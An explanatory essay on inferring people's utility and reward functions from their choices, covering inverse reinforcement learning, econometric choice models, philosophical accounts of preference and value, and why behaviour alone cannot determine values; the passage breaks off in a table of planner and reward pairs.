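# When a utility function inferred from behaviour is not what a person values

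## How a utility function is inferred from choices

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that a person ranks higher. Nobody can observe this function directly, so economists, psychologists and AI researchers infer it from what the person does, such as which train they catch, what they buy and how they drive home. The fitted function often predicts further choices well, but even then it can misstate what the person values. In that case it is a rule of thumb for part of their behaviour, and acting on it in other situations may harm them. Economists run this risk when they use inferred preferences to judge how a tax would affect people's welfare. AI researchers run it too, because some have proposed that machines learn human values by inferring them from behaviour, as Steinhardt and Evans note in a post on the AI Alignment Forum.

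The machinery behind all this is fairly small. It takes a handful of definitions, a formula for noisy choice, and Bayes' rule.

### The basic terms

If someone likes soup better than salad, and salad better than a sandwich, their utility function could assign the three lunches 3, 2 and 1. It could also assign them 30, 20 and 10, because the ranking is the same. The size of the gaps matters only when choices are noisy.

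Many decisions come in sequences, where one choice changes what is possible next. For these, the counterpart of a utility function is a reward function, which gives a number to each state or action along the way. For a drive across town, the reward might be minus 1 for every minute and minus 5 for every U-turn. A policy describes what an agent does, or how likely it is to do it, in every situation. "Car when it rains, train otherwise" is a policy for getting to work, and so is "train with probability 0.73, whatever the weather".

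The standard setting for sequences of choices is the Markov decision process. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action), a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount rate that gives less weight to later rewards. Without the reward function, this describes a situation but not what anyone in it wants. In Steinhardt and Evans's example of a car, the states are the car's possible positions and directions, the actions are the signals to the steering wheel and brakes, and the transition function is the physics of how the car responds. These are the same whether the driver is rushing to hospital or going to look at the sea. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL)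 starts from the description without the reward function, plus a record of what one driver did, and looks for a reward function that would explain the record.

Inferring a utility function from choices requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how what a person values leads to what they do, including their errors. Suppose a colleague orders the soup every Monday. If she reads the menu and picks her favourite, she likes soup. If she points at the first item without reading, her orders carry no information about whether she likes soup. The orders are the same in both cases, so the conclusion depends on the assumption. Some early work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumed that people choose optimally. Skalse and Abate call this often unrealistic, since people make mistakes and have limited information and reasoning ability. Many algorithms now assume some kind of noise instead.

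### Noisy choice and Bayes' rule

A common way to add the noise is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that a person chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / σ)

Here s is the situation, a is one of the options, and the sum runs over all the options a′. Q(s, a) is the value of taking option a now and choosing well afterwards, so it includes both the immediate reward and the discounted value of wherever a leads. For a one-off choice, Q is just the utility of the option. The number σ sets the amount of noise. With σ close to zero the person takes the best option every time, and with σ very large they might as well flip a coin. (Skalse and Abate write the same rule with a multiplier β, which equals 1/σ.)

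Only the gaps between options matter, so adding ten points to every option changes nothing. If two options are one σ apart, the person chooses the higher-utility one about 73% of the time. This rises to 88% at two σ and 95% at three. Real people depart from this rule in systematic ways, but it is convenient because an analyst can also use it to infer the gaps from the person's choices.

Running it backwards is Bayes' rule:

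P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × ∏ P(choice | R)

The analyst starts with a prior, P(R), which is a judgement of how plausible each candidate reward function is before seeing any data. For each candidate, the Boltzmann rule gives the probability of every choice the person made, and the analyst multiplies these probabilities together. Candidates that give the person's choices a higher probability gain weight, and the others lose it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ramachandran and Amir with bringing this approach into IRL in 2007. Dropping the prior and taking the candidate with the largest product gives maximum likelihood, the method economists most often use for this problem.

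Sequences of choices require extra computation, because to find the probability of one choice under a candidate R, the program must first solve the entire decision problem under that R. Most methods therefore run one loop inside another. The outer loop proposes a reward function, and the inner loop works out how somebody with that reward function would behave. In the widely used maximum-entropy version, with a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the correction to each weight at each round is the difference between how much of that feature the real trajectories contain and how much the simulated ones do. If real drivers make fewer U-turns than the simulated drivers, the program lowers the reward for U-turns and tries again, until the counts match.

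### A commuter and 100 mornings

Take a commuter who goes to work by train on 73 mornings out of 100 and by car on the other 27. Divide one Boltzmann probability by the other, take the logarithm, and the utility difference drops out:

U(train) − U(car) = σ × ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1.0 × σ

With σ set to 1, as is usual, the fitted difference is about 1.0.

A Bayesian analyst quickly becomes sure of this. Suppose the difference in utility could be 0, 1 or 2, all equally plausible at the start. If the commuter takes the train on seven of the first ten mornings, the probabilities become about 25%, 56% and 18%. After all hundred mornings, the probability that the difference is 1 is more than 99.9%, so the analyst seems to have solid knowledge about the commuter.

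The fitted utility difference reliably measures a ratio, the strength of the preference divided by the noise, σ. Suppose two commuters, Ana and Ben, choose between the train and the car, and their utilities are measured in euros. For Ana the train is worth €4 more than the car, but her mornings are chaotic and her σ is also €4. For Ben the train is worth only 50 cents more, and his σ is 50 cents. Both take the train on 73% of days, and both get a fitted difference of 1.0. If the railway raises the fare by €1, the train's advantage for Ana falls to €3, which is 0.75 σ, and she still takes it on 68% of days. For Ben the train becomes worth 50 cents less than the car, and he takes it on 27% of days. If the line closed instead, Ana would lose eight times as much as Ben.

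A strong preference acted on erratically can produce the same record of choices as a weak one acted on steadily. Observing more mornings with the same options only estimates the ratio of preference strength to noise more precisely. A fare change would help if the Boltzmann rule holds, because it supplies a known quantity to measure the noise against. This is a mild case of the general problem that many reward functions fit the same policy.

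### The same formula in econometrics

None of this is peculiar to machine learning. Economists have long practised revealed preference, the reading of preferences off choices, and Skalse and Abate relate IRL to that tradition. The closest relative is dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics that estimates preferences from sequences of choices among a limited number of options. Rawat and Rust survey the two fields side by side. (Rust is one of the founders of the econometric one: in 1987 he extended Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on one-off choices to sequences.)

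Economists derive the Boltzmann rule differently. They assume the person always picks the best option, and that the value of each option is Q(s, a) plus a shock ε(a) that the person can see and the analyst can't. ε might reflect a heavy bag one morning and a meeting across town on another. If the shocks are independent across options and follow a particular bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution, then the probability that the person chooses option a is exactly the Boltzmann formula, with σ as the scale of the shocks. Brian Ziebart and colleagues later reached the same formula in IRL by looking for the policy that is as random as possible while still matching the observed behaviour on a chosen list of features. Rawat and Rust conclude that the two models are nearly the same under the usual assumptions.

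The two traditions use the same arithmetic but interpret the noise differently. On the economists' reading, our commuter had good reasons on the 27 car days, and the car was the better option on each of them. Bayesian IRL, as Rawat and Rust describe it, treats the randomness as error, so the car days were lapses. An assistant that books the train every morning would prevent 27 mistakes if the car days were errors, but if the economists are right, it would put her on the train on 27 days when she had a good reason to drive, such as a heavy bag. Both readings fit the data equally well and give the same estimate of 1.0.

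Economists and IRL researchers also use the inferred function for different purposes. Economists mostly want to predict the effects of reforms that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data show little about what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danes want from cars under the high tax, then simulated other tax rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, as judged by the inferred preferences, while raising more revenue from cars and cutting carbon dioxide emissions. IRL researchers mostly want a reward function for training a machine in tasks such as scrambling an egg, where nobody knows how to write one by hand.

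### Copying a person and doing better than them

A railway deciding how many seats to provide needs to know that the commuter will turn up on 73% of mornings, but not why. A program that imitates her doesn't need the reason either. Skalse and Abate point out that when the aim is imitation, it doesn't much matter whether the inferred preferences are the person's true ones, as long as they help with the imitation. Some imitation methods skip the reward function and fit the policy directly to the data.

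An assistant that chooses on the commuter's behalf, and is supposed to choose better than she would, needs more than an accurate model of her choices. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, points out that although a more accurate model is better in most of machine learning, a perfectly accurate model of a person gets you a perfect mimic of that person "and no farther". Improving on someone's choices requires deciding which parts of their behaviour are mistakes and discarding only those, which makes the behavioural model the main part of the job. The assistant has to know whether the commuter's car days were lapses, and it can't learn that from a fit to the 73%.

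I think of this as the dividing line for everything that follows.

### The Google Maps route model

Google copied people's route choices at a very large scale to improve its route suggestions. Barnes, Abueg, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The states are stretches of road, the actions are turns, and the reward is a penalty for each step of the journey. The main result was a 16 to 24% improvement in route quality "at a global scale".

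"Route quality" here is the share of trips on which the suggested route exactly matches the route the person took. The improvement is the relative rise in that share over an older method, which ranked routes by travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The shares were as follows.

| Method | Driving, worldwide | Driving, nine metropolitan areas | Two-wheelers, nine metropolitan areas |
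|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| IRL, full model | 49.6% | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The worldwide gain for driving is 16% (15.9% in the paper). The 24% gain is for mopeds and scooters, which had no worldwide data, so the upper end of the range isn't global. Even with the full model, about half of driving trips differ somewhere from the suggested route. That's less bad than it sounds, because an average trip crosses about 100 stretches of road and a single different turn counts as a miss.

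This is a real success at matching the routes people took, but the score doesn't measure whether anybody was happier with their route. The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on, and some of them were presumably just following the app.

When the goal is only to match observed behaviour, people fit a reward function mainly because it is convenient. A policy for route-finding must cover every combination of position and destination, whereas one set of road costs works for all destinations. Google can compute the costs once, store them, and run an ordinary shortest-path search whenever somebody asks for directions.

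Some of the fitted numbers clearly aren't preferences. Most of the 360 million parameters are separate adjustments for individual links in the road network. In the nine metropolitan areas, a neural network without these adjustments matched 46.3% of driving trips, and adding them raised the figure to 50.3%, which is a bit more than half of the total gain over the hand-tuned method. One of the largest adjustments is in Nottingham, where the map data marked a road as private because of a gate. The gate is never closed, and people kept driving through it. The model gave the gated stretch a large positive reward, which offsets the error in the map and doesn't reflect any fondness for the gate. Other adjustments may well reflect real tastes, such as a liking for a street that is pleasant in ways the map doesn't record, but we can't tell which are which from the fit alone. Barnes and colleagues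 concede that their method will learn "some rewards which do not reflect users' true latent preferences".

This hardly matters for choosing a road to the station. Christiano thinks this kind of inference can work in narrow domains such as driving from one point to another, because people behave roughly rationally in them and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He doubts it would work for designing a city or running a company.

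## Three things an inferred utility function can stand for

The commuter took the train on 73 mornings out of 100, which gave a fitted utility difference of 1.0 in favour of the train. An analyst who reports that number could be making any of three claims.

If a utility function inferred from a commuter's choices scores the train 1.0 higher than the car, that number can stand for three things. It may summarise her behaviour, meaning that she chooses as if she were maximising the function, with some noise. This reading assumes nothing about her mind, and she might weigh up the options every morning or simply follow her neighbour to the station. The number may also be a claim about the cause of her choices, that something in her head ranks the train above the car and this ranking leads her to take it. Or it may mean that the train is better by her own standards, so that anyone who gets her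 to take it more often is doing her a favour.

Evidence that a utility function summarises someone's choices doesn't yet show that it describes their cause. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish an empirically adequate theory, which gets the observable facts right, from a true one, which must also get the unobservable facts right. Correct predictions about the commuter's next hundred mornings support adequacy. But if she is following her neighbour, the predictions will hold only until the neighbour moves away, even though her taste in transport hasn't changed. To support the causal claim, the analyst has to see something change, such as the neighbour, the fare or the timetable, and check whether the ranking still accounts for what she does.

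Confirming that a ranking causes her choices doesn't establish it as a standard for what she values either. Suppose she takes the train because a crash left her afraid of motorways, and she is paying a therapist to help her overcome the fear. The ranking drives her choices and continues to do so when fares and timetables change, but she would still be annoyed with an assistant that arranged her life around it. The analyst also needs a premise about which of her motives count, and observing her on more mornings won't provide it.

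Conversely, her own standard may predict her behaviour poorly. She may sincerely think that cycling would be best but never get on a bicycle.

### Partial heuristics

A partial heuristic is an inferred utility function that predicts choices in a limited range of situations without stating what the person values. Three questions help to identify one:

- Over which choices does it predict?
- Does it still predict when circumstances change?
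- Does the person endorse it?

Here, a person's endorsed values are the ones they would stand by if they were informed and had time to reflect, as opposed to whatever moves them at the moment.

The gate in Nottingham illustrates the questions. The large reward on the gated road offset the error in the map, so the model predicted local drivers' routes well, though no driver would endorse that reward. If somebody corrected the map but left the reward in place, the model would start sending drivers out of their way to use that road.

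Using a partial heuristic within its range is fine. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns against assuming that individual people have utility functions. In the comments, its author concedes that the assumption can be useful as long as people remember that it's a simplified model suited to certain situations.

Noise, reward hacking and over-optimisation of a proxy are different problems from a partial heuristic. Noise is random variation in a person's choices, and its effect on the estimate shrinks as more choices are observed. Reward hacking happens when a machine scores highly on its reward function without doing what its designers wanted. Over-optimisation of a proxy means optimising a measure that normally correlates with the goal until it no longer does. A partial heuristic can be free of noise, and it misstates what the person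 values even if no machine ever optimises it.

### Bob the smoker and the pilot's reflex

Steinhardt and Evans describe a long-term smoker, Bob, who would go on smoking even if there were an anti-smoking treatment that worked for everyone. He may be in denial about the health effects, or think he would go back to smoking whatever happened. A function that gives cigarettes a high utility summarises Bob's behaviour well. Unlike the function for the neighbour-following commuter, it also still predicts correctly after a large change in circumstances. In most of science that would count as strong support for a model.

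Steinhardt and Evans would expect an assistant working for Bob, a smoker, not to offer him cigarettes at random moments. They say this isn't paternalism, because the assistant would not be imposing someone else's values on him. Bob would keep smoking in many hypothetical situations, but that doesn't show that he values smoking. They also claim that standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms would miss a person's true values even with data from an infinite series of random counterfactual scenarios. People can often tell a smoker who values smoking from one who is addicted, but they rely on what they know about addiction and other people, which is hard to write down as an assumption in a model.

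Bob may value smoking, as some smokers do, but we can't tell from the inferred utility function. He could buy the same packets in every one of these scenarios whether or not he values smoking, and the same function would fit either way.

A better objection is that both suggested explanations for Bob's behaviour are beliefs. If he smokes because he is in denial, one of the counterfactual scenarios should be one where he has accepted the medical evidence, and there he might quit. A rich enough set of scenarios could therefore distinguish the two Bobs. I think this is right, but the analyst would have to pick out the scenarios with corrected beliefs as the ones that reveal his values. That choice depends on a judgement about what counts as a value, which doesn't come from the data. In a random sample, those scenarios get no more weight than the ones where he is misinformed or in a hurry.

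Bob's function predicts his behaviour in many situations and keeps doing so when circumstances change, but he doesn't endorse it. It's a partial heuristic with an unusually large range, although it covers only his behaviour around cigarettes.

In the other hard case, a video shows two people flying a plane. Someone attacks one of the pilots, who hits back by reflex. Steinhardt and Evans ask whether the blow is an action that tells us anything about his values. Software that infers values from video must first sort the footage into actions, and if it counts the blow as an action, it has already treated it as evidence of his values. Suppose that pilots in such videos hit back nine times out of ten. The Boltzmann formula then gives a preference for hitting of about 2.2 σ, just as it would if they chose one lunch over another nine times out of ten. The algorithm can't detect this mistake, because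 it never observes the mental processes that distinguish a reflex from a decision.

Bob's craving really is a motive, so a function that assigns a high utility to cigarettes might be reasonable as a claim about causes, but it fails as a standard. For the pilot, the causal claim is doubtful, since he may not have weighed outcomes at all. He might still approve of the blow afterwards, on the ground that people may defend themselves, but the function would then agree with his values by luck.

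### Desires that a person disowns

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a standard example of the addict, who can desire a drug and also desire not to desire it. Sotala (2016) recounts this example in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, arguing that a plain utility function has trouble with such conflicts. Frankfurt compared this unwilling addict with a willing one, who has the same craving and is glad to have it. Both take the drug, so a function fitted to their choices would give it the same utility in each case, but only the willing addict would accept that function as a statement of what he values.

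Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still just a desire, so it isn't clear why it should have more authority than the craving. On his view, people judge what is worth pursuing, but they can be motivated to act against those judgements. The craving doesn't reflect what the addict values because the addict doesn't judge the drug to be worth taking. An analyst following Frankfurt would try to find out what people wish they wanted, while one following Watson would try to find out what they think is worthwhile. The answers will often agree, but the analyst can't infer either from the addict's purchases.

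A test for young children called "Less Is More" gives a less dramatic example. The experimenter shows a child a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and explains that the child will get the treats on the tray they do *not* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats anyway and get two, even though they understand the rule. A utility function fitted to these choices would assign higher utility to fewer treats. Sotala notes that the researchers didn't report how the children reacted, but presumes that they weren't particularly happy.

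Sotala also draws on work by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who found that wanting something and liking it depend on distinct neural processes, so an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. Because choices mostly reflect wanting, Sotala suggests, as a preliminary conjecture, that a machine that learns human values should concentrate on what people like. This would help with compulsions, where people want things they don't like. But liking something is also different from endorsing it. Someone can dislike sitting up all night with a sick relative and still be willing to do it again.

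As that example suggests, "good by the person's own lights" can mean either what is good *for* the person or what the person stands for. Amartya Sen's 1977 essay "Rational Fools" is about this difference. If other people's suffering makes you feel bad, then helping them also makes you better off, and Sen calls this sympathy. If you help because you think the suffering is wrong, and would do so even if it made you worse off, he calls it commitment. Because people act from commitment, their choices may not show what is best for their own welfare. An economist who uses one ranking to describe what someone chooses, what serves their interests and what they believe in is assuming that the three never differ. The "rational fool" of the title is a person who really does have only one ranking.

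The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman holds that a preference is a total comparative evaluation. As Thoma (2021) explains in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, this means that a person who prefers one option judges it better after weighing everything she finds relevant. That includes moral commitments as well as comfort and price. Such a preference is a mental state that helps cause choices. It isn't a measure of welfare, and Hausman accepts it as evidence of welfare only where people are pursuing their own good and are competent judges of it. If the commuter takes a slow, crowded train because of her carbon emissions, she prefers the train and may well endorse her choice, yet the car might still be better for her. An assistant would have to know whether it was supposed to promote her preferences or her welfare.

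### The case for sticking to choices

Many economists would regard most of this as outside economics. *The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) states that position most boldly. Dietrich and List divide the position into three claims: that only evidence about choices should test an economic theory; that a theory's content consists only of what it implies about choices, so two theories with the same implications are the same theory; and that a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some function.

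Suppose a psychologist proposes an improved theory of how people decide, based on brain scans. If it predicts different choices, economists can test it on choices. Otherwise, Gul and Pesendorfer consider it irrelevant to economics. A person's choices among gambles can reveal how averse to risk they are, but a brain scan can't.

Thoma reaches a similar position with a different argument. According to both common sense and psychology, people choose in many ways, including by habit, on impulse, out of obligation and after long thought. If a model fits the resulting choices, it can be sensible to leave their causes unspecified, so that the same model can cover all of these cases. It can even cover rats and pigeons, to which researchers have applied decision theory with some success.

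Thoma also argues against reading a utility function as a description of mental states. Someone might drink coffee on Monday because she likes the taste, and tea on Tuesday because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To describe her as consistent, the model needs a preference for coffee on a day without an important meeting over tea on such a day, and the reverse preference for days with one. The descriptions get longer as more circumstances matter, but she needn't have any attitude that detailed in her head. She likes coffee and wants to stay calm. On Thoma's account, the preferences in the model redescribe her choices, and they help anybody interested in her mind to uncover the simpler desires underneath.

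*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) sets out critics' two standard replies. The first is that choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs. Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it's avocado cream. If an analyst concludes that she prefers to eat wasabi by the spoonful, his next prediction will probably be wrong. The second is that a preference must be more than a pattern of choices if it is to cause them. If a preference for the vegetarian dish were only a pattern of choosing it, "she chose it because she preferred it" would mean only "she chose it because she chose it".

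Defenders of revealed preference have answered both objections. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that the analyst must describe the options in a way that reflects the person's state of mind, so Sam's choice counts as a choice of avocado cream. She regards this as a limited concession that leaves preference itself behavioural. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, rejects the demand that explanations cite causes and argues that a theory can explain by unifying.

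Thoma's concession seems to me a problem if choices are supposed to be the only evidence, because nobody can tell from the spoonful alone that Sam took it for avocado. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that standard economics already makes meaningful use of other evidence, because some of its content can't be obtained from any choice procedure. Dietrich and List also distinguish the evidence for a theory from its subject matter. Archaeologists, for example, use broken pots to support theories about how people lived. Beck points out that one can keep the black box without accepting Thoma's view, by treating a preference as a real mental state, defined by its role in causing behaviour, and saying nothing about how the brain produces it.

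I think the defenders are largely right about prediction. A railway planning its seats can work from a summary of choices, and speculating about passengers' inner lives could easily make its forecast worse. But their argument requires giving up the other readings of the utility function. If the two explanations for the commuter's 27 car days, lapses or good reasons, imply the same choices, then they are the same theory by Gul and Pesendorfer's criterion. Treating them as the same is harmless when forecasting demand, but not when an assistant is booking her tickets.

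According to Dietrich and List, Gul and Pesendorfer do allow one way of using choices as a standard, which is to judge an institution by whether it could make somebody better off, as measured by revealed preferences, without making anyone else worse off. This test is modest, and sensible if people mostly choose well, but it does not distinguish Bob's cigarettes from his groceries.

### Whether there is a single function to find

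For some choices, a person may have no existing set of values to infer. In experiments from the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people picked the safer bet, then named a higher price for the riskier one. A utility function fitted to their picks therefore ranks the bets in the opposite order from one fitted to their prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic came to think that people often construct a preference when a question calls for one, and that the wording of the question helps shape it.

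*Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* describes decision field theory, a model of how this construction might work. Suppose option A pays 200 if one event happens and loses 200 if another does, while option B loses 500 in the first event and pays 500 in the second. Support for A builds up while a person thinks about the first event, and support for B builds up when their attention shifts to the second. They choose whichever option's support first reaches a threshold. Under time pressure the threshold is low and they tend to stick with the status quo, whereas longer deliberation makes the better option more likely to win. The same person facing the same payoffs can therefore choose differently depending on how long they had and what they thought about first.

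How far this undermines the search for a utility function depends on the choice. Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets were unfamiliar and close in value, so the way the question was asked could easily influence the answer. People don't need to construct a preference when the choice is clear, such as whether to be set on fire. For close choices, though, it may be a mistake to ask which of the two fitted functions is the real one, because both are partial heuristics, one for picking a bet and one for pricing it.

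"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) goes further, arguing that preferences represent human values poorly to begin with. This is partly because some values may not be comparable on a single scale, and partly because preferences leave out the content of values, such as what makes an act kind or unfair. The paper proposes that AI systems meet standards appropriate to their social role, agreed among the people affected, instead of maximising anybody's utility function. A medical assistant, for example, would aim to be a good medical assistant. This avoids having to recover a utility function from each person, but the people affected still have to agree on the standards despite their disagreements.

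De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is more optimistic. He notes that behaviour covers only a fraction of what people care about. For example, he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had an opportunity to show it. Yet he can be confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, a stranger to him, doesn't want one either, because he can infer it from other things the cousin presumably values, such as staying healthy. He proposes that machines do the same, inferring values from other values as well as from behaviour.

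A utility function gets in the way of this because it records how much a person values something without recording why. De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. She doesn't enjoy being vaccinated. She values it because she expects it to keep her from getting flu. He writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is what o is worth in itself, and Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes, on the person's own beliefs, to the expected value of some further outcome x. Let flu be worth −100 to Miriam and no flu 0, and suppose she believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 8%. The impact is then −8 − (−20) = 12. If the injection itself is worth −2, being vaccinated is worth 10 to her.

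An IRL program that observed Miriam might record only that being vaccinated is worth 10. This predicts her behaviour well until she learns that she is already immune. The impact then drops to zero, so the vaccination is worth −2 and she stays at home, but an assistant using the stored value would still book the appointment. If the program had recorded why she wanted the vaccination, it would have predicted that she would stay at home, and it could also have inferred that she would want to avoid a colleague with flu.

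Sotala gives a historical example of the same problem. American law traditionally gave landowners everything above their land, up to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes arrived, it became unclear whether a farmer could sue an airline for trespass. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. This revision is sensible if the point of owning land is to use it. But a preference for owning everything above one's land doesn't alone show whether the reasons for it extend to a passing aeroplane.

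The proposal assumes that people's values are coherent. De Font-Reaulx thinks they are, and cites neuroscience research that explains motivation through computations of expected value. The assumption fits Miriam better than it fits Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers. Inferring someone's reasons from behaviour also remains uncertain, since Miriam might have got the vaccine because her employer insisted. And recording the reasons doesn't settle which of a person's values to act on. De Font-Reaulx imagines someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe that it does negligible harm. His method could represent both the value and the mistaken belief behind it, but he leaves open whether an AI should help this person smoke.

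## Why choices alone cannot determine values

Several of the puzzles so far seem to come from a lack of data. Observing Miriam after she learned that she was immune, or the commuter after her neighbour moved away, would have helped to explain what they did. But reward functions are unidentifiable when several of them fit the behaviour equally well, because more of the same data cannot show which one is right. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, and some disappears once the observer sees the person in new situations. The rest would remain even with a complete record of everything the person would ever do.

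### Ambiguity that more observation can remove

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, start from a division that Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh drew in 2016. Amin and Singh call an ambiguity representational when two reward functions express the same preferences in different numbers, like the lunches scored 3, 2 and 1 or 30, 20 and 10. In a sequence of choices, adding a constant to every reward is just as harmless, provided that every course of action lasts equally long. (For a drive that ends on arrival, it can matter. If a driver loses 1 point a minute and the constant adds 2, she gains a point for every minute on the road, and her best plan is never to arrive.)

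Experimental unidentifiability, in Amin and Singh's terms, comes from seeing the person in too few environments. Imagine a driver who can leave home by the left road, which leads to a roundabout, or by the right road, which leads to a bridge. She always goes left. Here are two reward functions that explain this:

| | Left road | Roundabout to work | Right road | Bridge to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
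| Function A | −10 | −10 | −5 | −20 |
| Function B | 0 | −20 | −5 | −20 |

Under both functions she loses 20 points by going left and 25 by going right, so watching her on more ordinary mornings won't help tell them apart. Then roadworks divert the left road to the bridge. Under function A she would now lose 30 points by going left and should switch to the right road, but under function B she would still lose 20 and should keep going left. If she chooses well, her route on that one morning shows which of the two functions is hers.

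Function B moves ten points of penalty from one leg of the journey to the next, a change called potential shaping. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) lists potential shaping as one reason why demonstrations in a single environment don't determine the reward. Another reason is that the rewards of places the person can't reach don't affect what she does. According to Amin and Singh, an observer can remove experimental unidentifiability by watching optimal behaviour in environments that together cover every possible transition function.

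How much ambiguity remains depends on the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate characterise the ambiguity exactly for three models: a person who chooses optimally, one who follows the Boltzmann rule, and one who acts as randomly as possible while still earning a high reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell did this for optimal behaviour in 2000, but only for rewards that depend on the current state. Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on the action and its result, so their analysis can distinguish a driver who dislikes turning left from one who dislikes ending up at the bridge. They find that allowing these rewards reveals structure that earlier analyses missed.

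In practice nobody can watch a person in every possible environment, so it helps to choose the environments well. Earlier work had shown that two sufficiently different environments can be enough. Villin and colleagues give a method for choosing them. For each available environment, their program estimates how much the person's best behaviour would change if the reward changed slightly in a given direction. If the behaviour wouldn't change, demonstrations in that environment give no information about that direction. The program first tries each environment to get a rough estimate, then requests demonstrations where they would add the most new information. After n rounds, the guaranteed limit on the error is roughly proportional to 1/n, regardless of how many environments are available. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

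This method is useful for a robotics lab that can cheaply change the friction of a table but must pay a skilled operator for every demonstration. It assumes that the operator acts optimally apart from noise of a known size. If that assumption is wrong, the guarantees include an extra error proportional to how far the operator falls short of optimal behaviour.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the assumption that anybody in the data chooses optimally. For each person, the analyst declares an upper bound, ε, on how far that person's behaviour falls short of the best available. The method keeps every reward function consistent with all these bounds. Adding people to the data can shrink this set but never enlarge it. With enough variety in the data, the set can narrow towards the reward functions that fit ideal behaviour,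 even if nobody in the data came close to ideal.

Suppose someone always picks tea over coffee. Kim and colleagues use rewards that are never negative and add up to 1, so let tea be worth x to her and coffee 1 − x. Let ε be the limit the analyst sets on her errors. If she makes no errors (ε = 0), x must be at least 0.5. With ε = 0.2, x can be as low as 0.4, and with ε = 1 it can be anything from 0 to 1. A function that values both drinks at 0.5 fits her choices at every ε. An analyst who sets no limit on her errors therefore learns nothing about her tastes from her choices, and must base any limit on something other than those choices.

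### The "easy goal inference problem"

Christiano isolates this difficulty by assuming that the observer has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He calls this the easy goal inference problem because it leaves out all the practical obstacles, and he considers it wide open.

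A complete table of the commuter's behaviour would show how she would travel under every fare and timetable, and what she would do if her neighbour moved away. It would also include her answer to "What do you really want?", but that answer is itself behaviour and doesn't settle what she values. She may be flattering herself or telling the questioner what he would like to hear, and the table will contain different answers to different wordings of the question.

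To do better than the commuter, an assistant needs an account of her mistakes, which the table doesn't contain. Such an account is easy to give for a chess player who will blunder away her queen in a certain position. The rules fix the aim of the game, so the lost queen is a mistake and the rest of her plan is intended. Nothing comparable fixes what the commuter is trying to achieve in the mornings.

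The usual methods of machine learning can't identify the right account of someone's mistakes, because they select models for accurate prediction. A wrong account, combined with suitably wrong values, predicts exactly the same choices as the right account combined with the right values, so more data would not distinguish them.

Christiano doesn't expect anyone to write down an account of human error by hand. Boltzmann rationality and similar models of error are very simple, whereas real decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, he thinks it is most likely something like "reproductive success", which isn't what a person values. Listing all the ways people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would probably be as hard as modelling their behaviour completely. Cognitive science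 might one day solve the problem, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question was badly defined.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann proved theorems about a similar problem. They also assume that the observer already knows the person's entire policy, π. A planner, p, is a function that turns a reward function into a policy, and it represents all of the person's rationality and bias. A planner and a reward function R are compatible with the person if p(R) = π. This means that someone with those values and that way of acting on them would do exactly what she does.

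Armstrong and Mindermann prove (Theorem 1) that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof, which they rightly call trivial, is to let p be the planner that outputs π whatever the reward function. So if the planner can be anything, the policy rules out no reward function.

For the tea drinker, three of the compatible pairs are:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What she picks | What an assistant maximising her reward would serve |
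|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | −1 | Tea | Tea |
| Perfectly anti-rational: always takes the worst option | −1 | 1 | Tea | Coffee |
| Rote: takes tea whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Tea | Either |

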